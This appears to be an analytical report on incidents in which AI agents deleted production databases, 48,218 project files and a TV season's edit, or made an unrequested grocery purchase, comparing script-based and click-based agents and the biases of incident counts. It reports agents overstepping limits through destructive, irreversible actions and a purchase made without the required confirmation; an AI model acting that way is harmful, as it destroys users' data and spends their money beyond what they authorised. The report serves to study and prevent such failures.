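
In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the production database of a personal website. The agent was running in Claude Code, and the developer had let it run commands and fix problems on its own. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, the agent used Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure. The relevant part of its command was:

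```
prisma migrate diff ... --shadow-database-url <live database>
```

`migrate diff` compares two versions of a database's structure. It can use a shadow database, a disposable copy that Prisma empties and then rebuilds from a record of earlier changes. The agent supplied the live database's address for the shadow database, so Prisma emptied all 22 live tables. It then started rebuilding them from an outdated record, which left two tables missing.

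This happened within about ten minutes of the developer first trying Claude Code. Nobody seems to have reported how long the deletion itself took. The agent noticed the problem itself and said it had to stop and check for damage. It then told the developer that the database was destroyed and accepted the blame. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026).

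The account comes from the developer's own Reddit post, but the mechanism is well documented. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) explains that Prisma wipes a shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. Madden writes for Prisma and is promoting its new version, which has no shadow database, so he has a commercial reason to emphasize the old design's flaws, though he is also admitting a danger in his own company's product.

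Prisma had already added a safeguard for agents, but it did not cover `migrate diff`. *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* describes a check that detects several popular agents and requires explicit confirmation before they run `migrate reset`, which deletes a database's contents by design. The developer had approved broad access in advance, but even a prompt for `migrate diff` might not have helped, because the command sounds like a harmless comparison and the developer would have had to recognize the address as the live database's.

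Clicking would probably have prevented this accident, because an agent editing records in a web console would have no reason to specify a disposable database. But Supabase, the service that hosted the database, also has a web editor for running database commands, so an agent limited to the browser could still delete a table. A separate test database would have protected the live one whether the agent clicked or scripted. Read-only access would also have prevented the deletion, but the agent couldn't have made the repairs the developer wanted.

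### 48,000 files behind folder links

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds from a working project, a program for analyzing historical stock-option prices. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to make and test its repairs on copies, without changing the original files. The first ten of eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the developer's name for a test copy of the project.

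An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote one to delete the old copy, as Antipov reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026). The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to folders elsewhere on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted files there.

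The difference between a safe script and a dangerous one can be very small. This simplified version deletes a folder's contents without following junctions:

```
def clear(folder):
    for item in contents(folder):
        if is_junction(item):
            remove_link(item)    # keeps the files it points to
        elif is_folder(item):
            clear(item)
        else:
            delete(item)
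```

If the agent leaves out the check for junctions and the line below it, the program treats each junction as a normal folder and deletes the live files in the folder it points to. A reviewer could read every line of the faulty version and still miss the problem, because the mistake is missing code.

A dry run might have revealed the problem, but only to someone who looked at the total. The script reached the live files through folders inside the mirror, so it would probably have listed them under the mirror's path, and the individual names could have looked correct. But the list would have had 55,550 entries, more than seven times the 7,332 files that belonged to the old mirror. A limit of 10,000 deletions, checked before any files were deleted, would have stopped the run without anyone reading the list.

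The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents needed to restore them were gone. The developer said there was no up-to-date copy on a remote server, and there is no report of a full recovery. The agent's message, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something," arrived only after the script had finished. The script deleted an average of 539 files a second, so even if someone had stopped it after ten seconds, it would already have deleted about 5,400 files.

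It is unclear whether the developer approved the script before it ran. The agent needed no password or token because the developer's normal file access was enough. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows, so it probably offered no protection.

An agent that clicks could have selected the old mirror and pressed Delete, which is one action however many files the folder contains. It would have had no reason to delete the 48,218 files one by one, which would have taken about 40 hours at three seconds a file and given the developer plenty of time to notice. Clicking might still have helped because of how file managers handle deletion. If the file manager removed only the junctions, the live project would have survived. If it followed them, the files would usually have gone to the recycle bin, provided they fit.

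The script left one useful piece of evidence, a log of the number of deletions, which let the developer work out how many were in the live project. A click on "Delete" might have left only a screenshot of a folder disappearing.

All of this comes from one person. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and the Reddit post is no longer available.

### The Swedish television season

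The fourth case shows how little the public may learn about an incident. In October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of an upcoming season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition. The newspaper's sources said this happened after the production company, Mastiff, gave the agent access to a server (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*).

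The channel TV4 was due to broadcast the show from November 22 but postponed it until 2027. Its program director, Mia Lindqvist, denied that an AI agent had acted independently and said the loss was due to the "human factor" and "not AI". Landymore observes that this doesn't rule out AI involvement. For example, a person might have told an agent to delete the wrong folder.

Lindqvist did explain the recovery clearly. The backup had failed, but the raw footage survived, so the company could edit the season again. Nobody has publicly established whether an agent clicked or ran a script, which credential it used, what anyone approved, how long the deletion took or who noticed it. The case is a good argument for testing backups, but without those details it can't support any conclusion about clicks and scripts.

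### A grocery order made by clicking

The best-known unwanted action by a clicking agent was a small grocery purchase. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist for The Washington Post, reported that OpenAI's browser agent Operator had bought him a dozen eggs without asking, when he had asked it only to find a cheap price. The order came to $31.43, including delivery and other charges. Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before a purchase, and OpenAI acknowledged that this safeguard had failed.

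The agent had to click through several pages to place the order, so someone could have stopped it at several points. This didn't help, because Fowler thought he had asked for a price search and had no reason to watch each step. A harness that receives only coordinates also couldn't have distinguished the click that placed the order from any other click.

If the agent had used a typed tool such as `place_order`, the harness could have held the purchase until Fowler confirmed it. With a free-form script that had access to his account and saved card, the agent might have bought the eggs as easily as it did by clicking.

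Operator is an old product, and one grocery order is weak evidence about current agents. Tests such as those by Shayegani and colleagues provide much more evidence of harm by agents that act through the screen.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Action and access | What a person had approved | Time | Who noticed | Recovery | Would clicking have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | One API request, with an account-wide token | Work in staging; approval of the command unclear | 9 seconds | Founder raised the alarm within 10 minutes | Host restored the data about two days later | Probably not, but the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo it |
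| Website database, July 2026 | Prisma command, with direct database access | Broad use of the live database | Within about 10 minutes of starting | Agent | Developer recovered or rebuilt most of it | Probably |
| Project files, September 2026 | Deletion script, with the user's file access | Rebuilding a test copy; approval of the script unclear | 103 seconds | Agent, after the script finished | No full recovery reported | Possibly, or the recycle bin might have kept the files |
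| Swedish television season, October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Raw footage survived, finished edit lost | Unclear |
| Operator purchase, February 2025 | Clicks in a grocery account that could charge a card | A price search | Probably minutes | User | $31.43 spent | No, the agent was clicking |

In the three cases with a clear account of the commands, the agent had more access than it needed. The PocketOS agent was working in staging but could use a token that covered the whole account. The database agent could practice on live data, and the file agent could delete the only complete copy of a project. Narrower access would have been more reliable protection than clicking, which might have helped in each case, but for a different reason each time.

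The agents also reported two of the losses themselves, which probably saved the developers some time but didn't bring back the files. In the PocketOS case, the agent explained itself only when Crane asked.

### Why incident counts are not rates

The table lists more incidents involving scripts than clicks, but it isn't a random sample, so it doesn't show that scripts are more dangerous. Comparing the risks would require knowing how many tasks agents completed with each method, how often something went wrong, and how likely each kind of mistake was to become public.

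Suppose agents complete 20 times as many tasks with scripts as with clicks, and losses caused by scripts are ten times as likely to be publicly reported. These figures are invented to show the effect:

| | Clicking | Scripting |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Chance of harm per task | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harmful tasks | 200 | 2,000 |
| Share that people report | 1% | 10% |
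| Public reports | 2 | 200 |

Here, scripts account for 100 times as many reports, although each task is only half as likely to cause harm.

Incident reports are probably skewed toward agents that use commands and scripts. Coding agents, which mostly work this way, are probably much more widely used than agents that work only through the screen. They also tend to have more valuable access: a developer's laptop may hold keys to company servers, while a shopping agent may have only one account and a payment card. Comparing the worst accidents of each type would therefore partly measure the access people had given them.

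Sudden losses are also easier to notice. A company whose database disappears knows within minutes, and the story may attract wide attention. Crane's post received more than 6.8 million views. If an agent archives the wrong invoice by clicking, the office may not discover it for months, and may then assume that an employee made the mistake, especially if the agent was using that employee's account.

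Scripts also leave evidence that is easy to share. In the Cursor forum thread *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C: Drive and Deleted Everything*, someone replying could identify the exact deletion commands from a screenshot. Crane published the one request that deleted his database. Explaining a wrong click would require the right screenshot, the coordinates and perhaps several earlier steps.

Incident databases have the same biases because they depend largely on public reports. The AI Incident Database accepts a variant of a known incident even if nobody has reported it elsewhere, which implies that a new incident normally needs an outside report first. A mistake that never reaches a news site or forum is therefore unlikely to get an entry.

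An incident database can also preserve an early mistake. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written summary dated April 27, lists "significant data loss" even though Crane had announced the recovery the day before. Using such entries to estimate how often losses are permanent would give too high a figure.

The 48,000-file case can look better supported than it is because four articles cover it, all based on one developer's account. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the case from the developer's Reddit post. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* and InternetUA both relied on TechRadar, while Antipov linked to the same Reddit post.

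Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in making the danger look large. Its collection may be useful for finding cases, but it doesn't show how often agents cause damage, because it leaves out the tasks that went well. The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected have the same limitation.

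People can also blame the wrong party. An employee or company may find it convenient to blame an AI agent for a human mistake, and an AI company may prefer to blame the customer's settings. Either may have happened in the dispute over the Swedish television season, but outsiders can't tell unless the people involved publish logs.

The companies that run agents could better measure the difference. They could give the same model the same tasks and permissions, assign clicking or scripting at random, and check every result for unwanted changes, including those no user complained about. They would also need to record how much damage each mistake caused and whether it was reversible, because a count of incidents alone would treat a misplaced file and a deleted database as equal.
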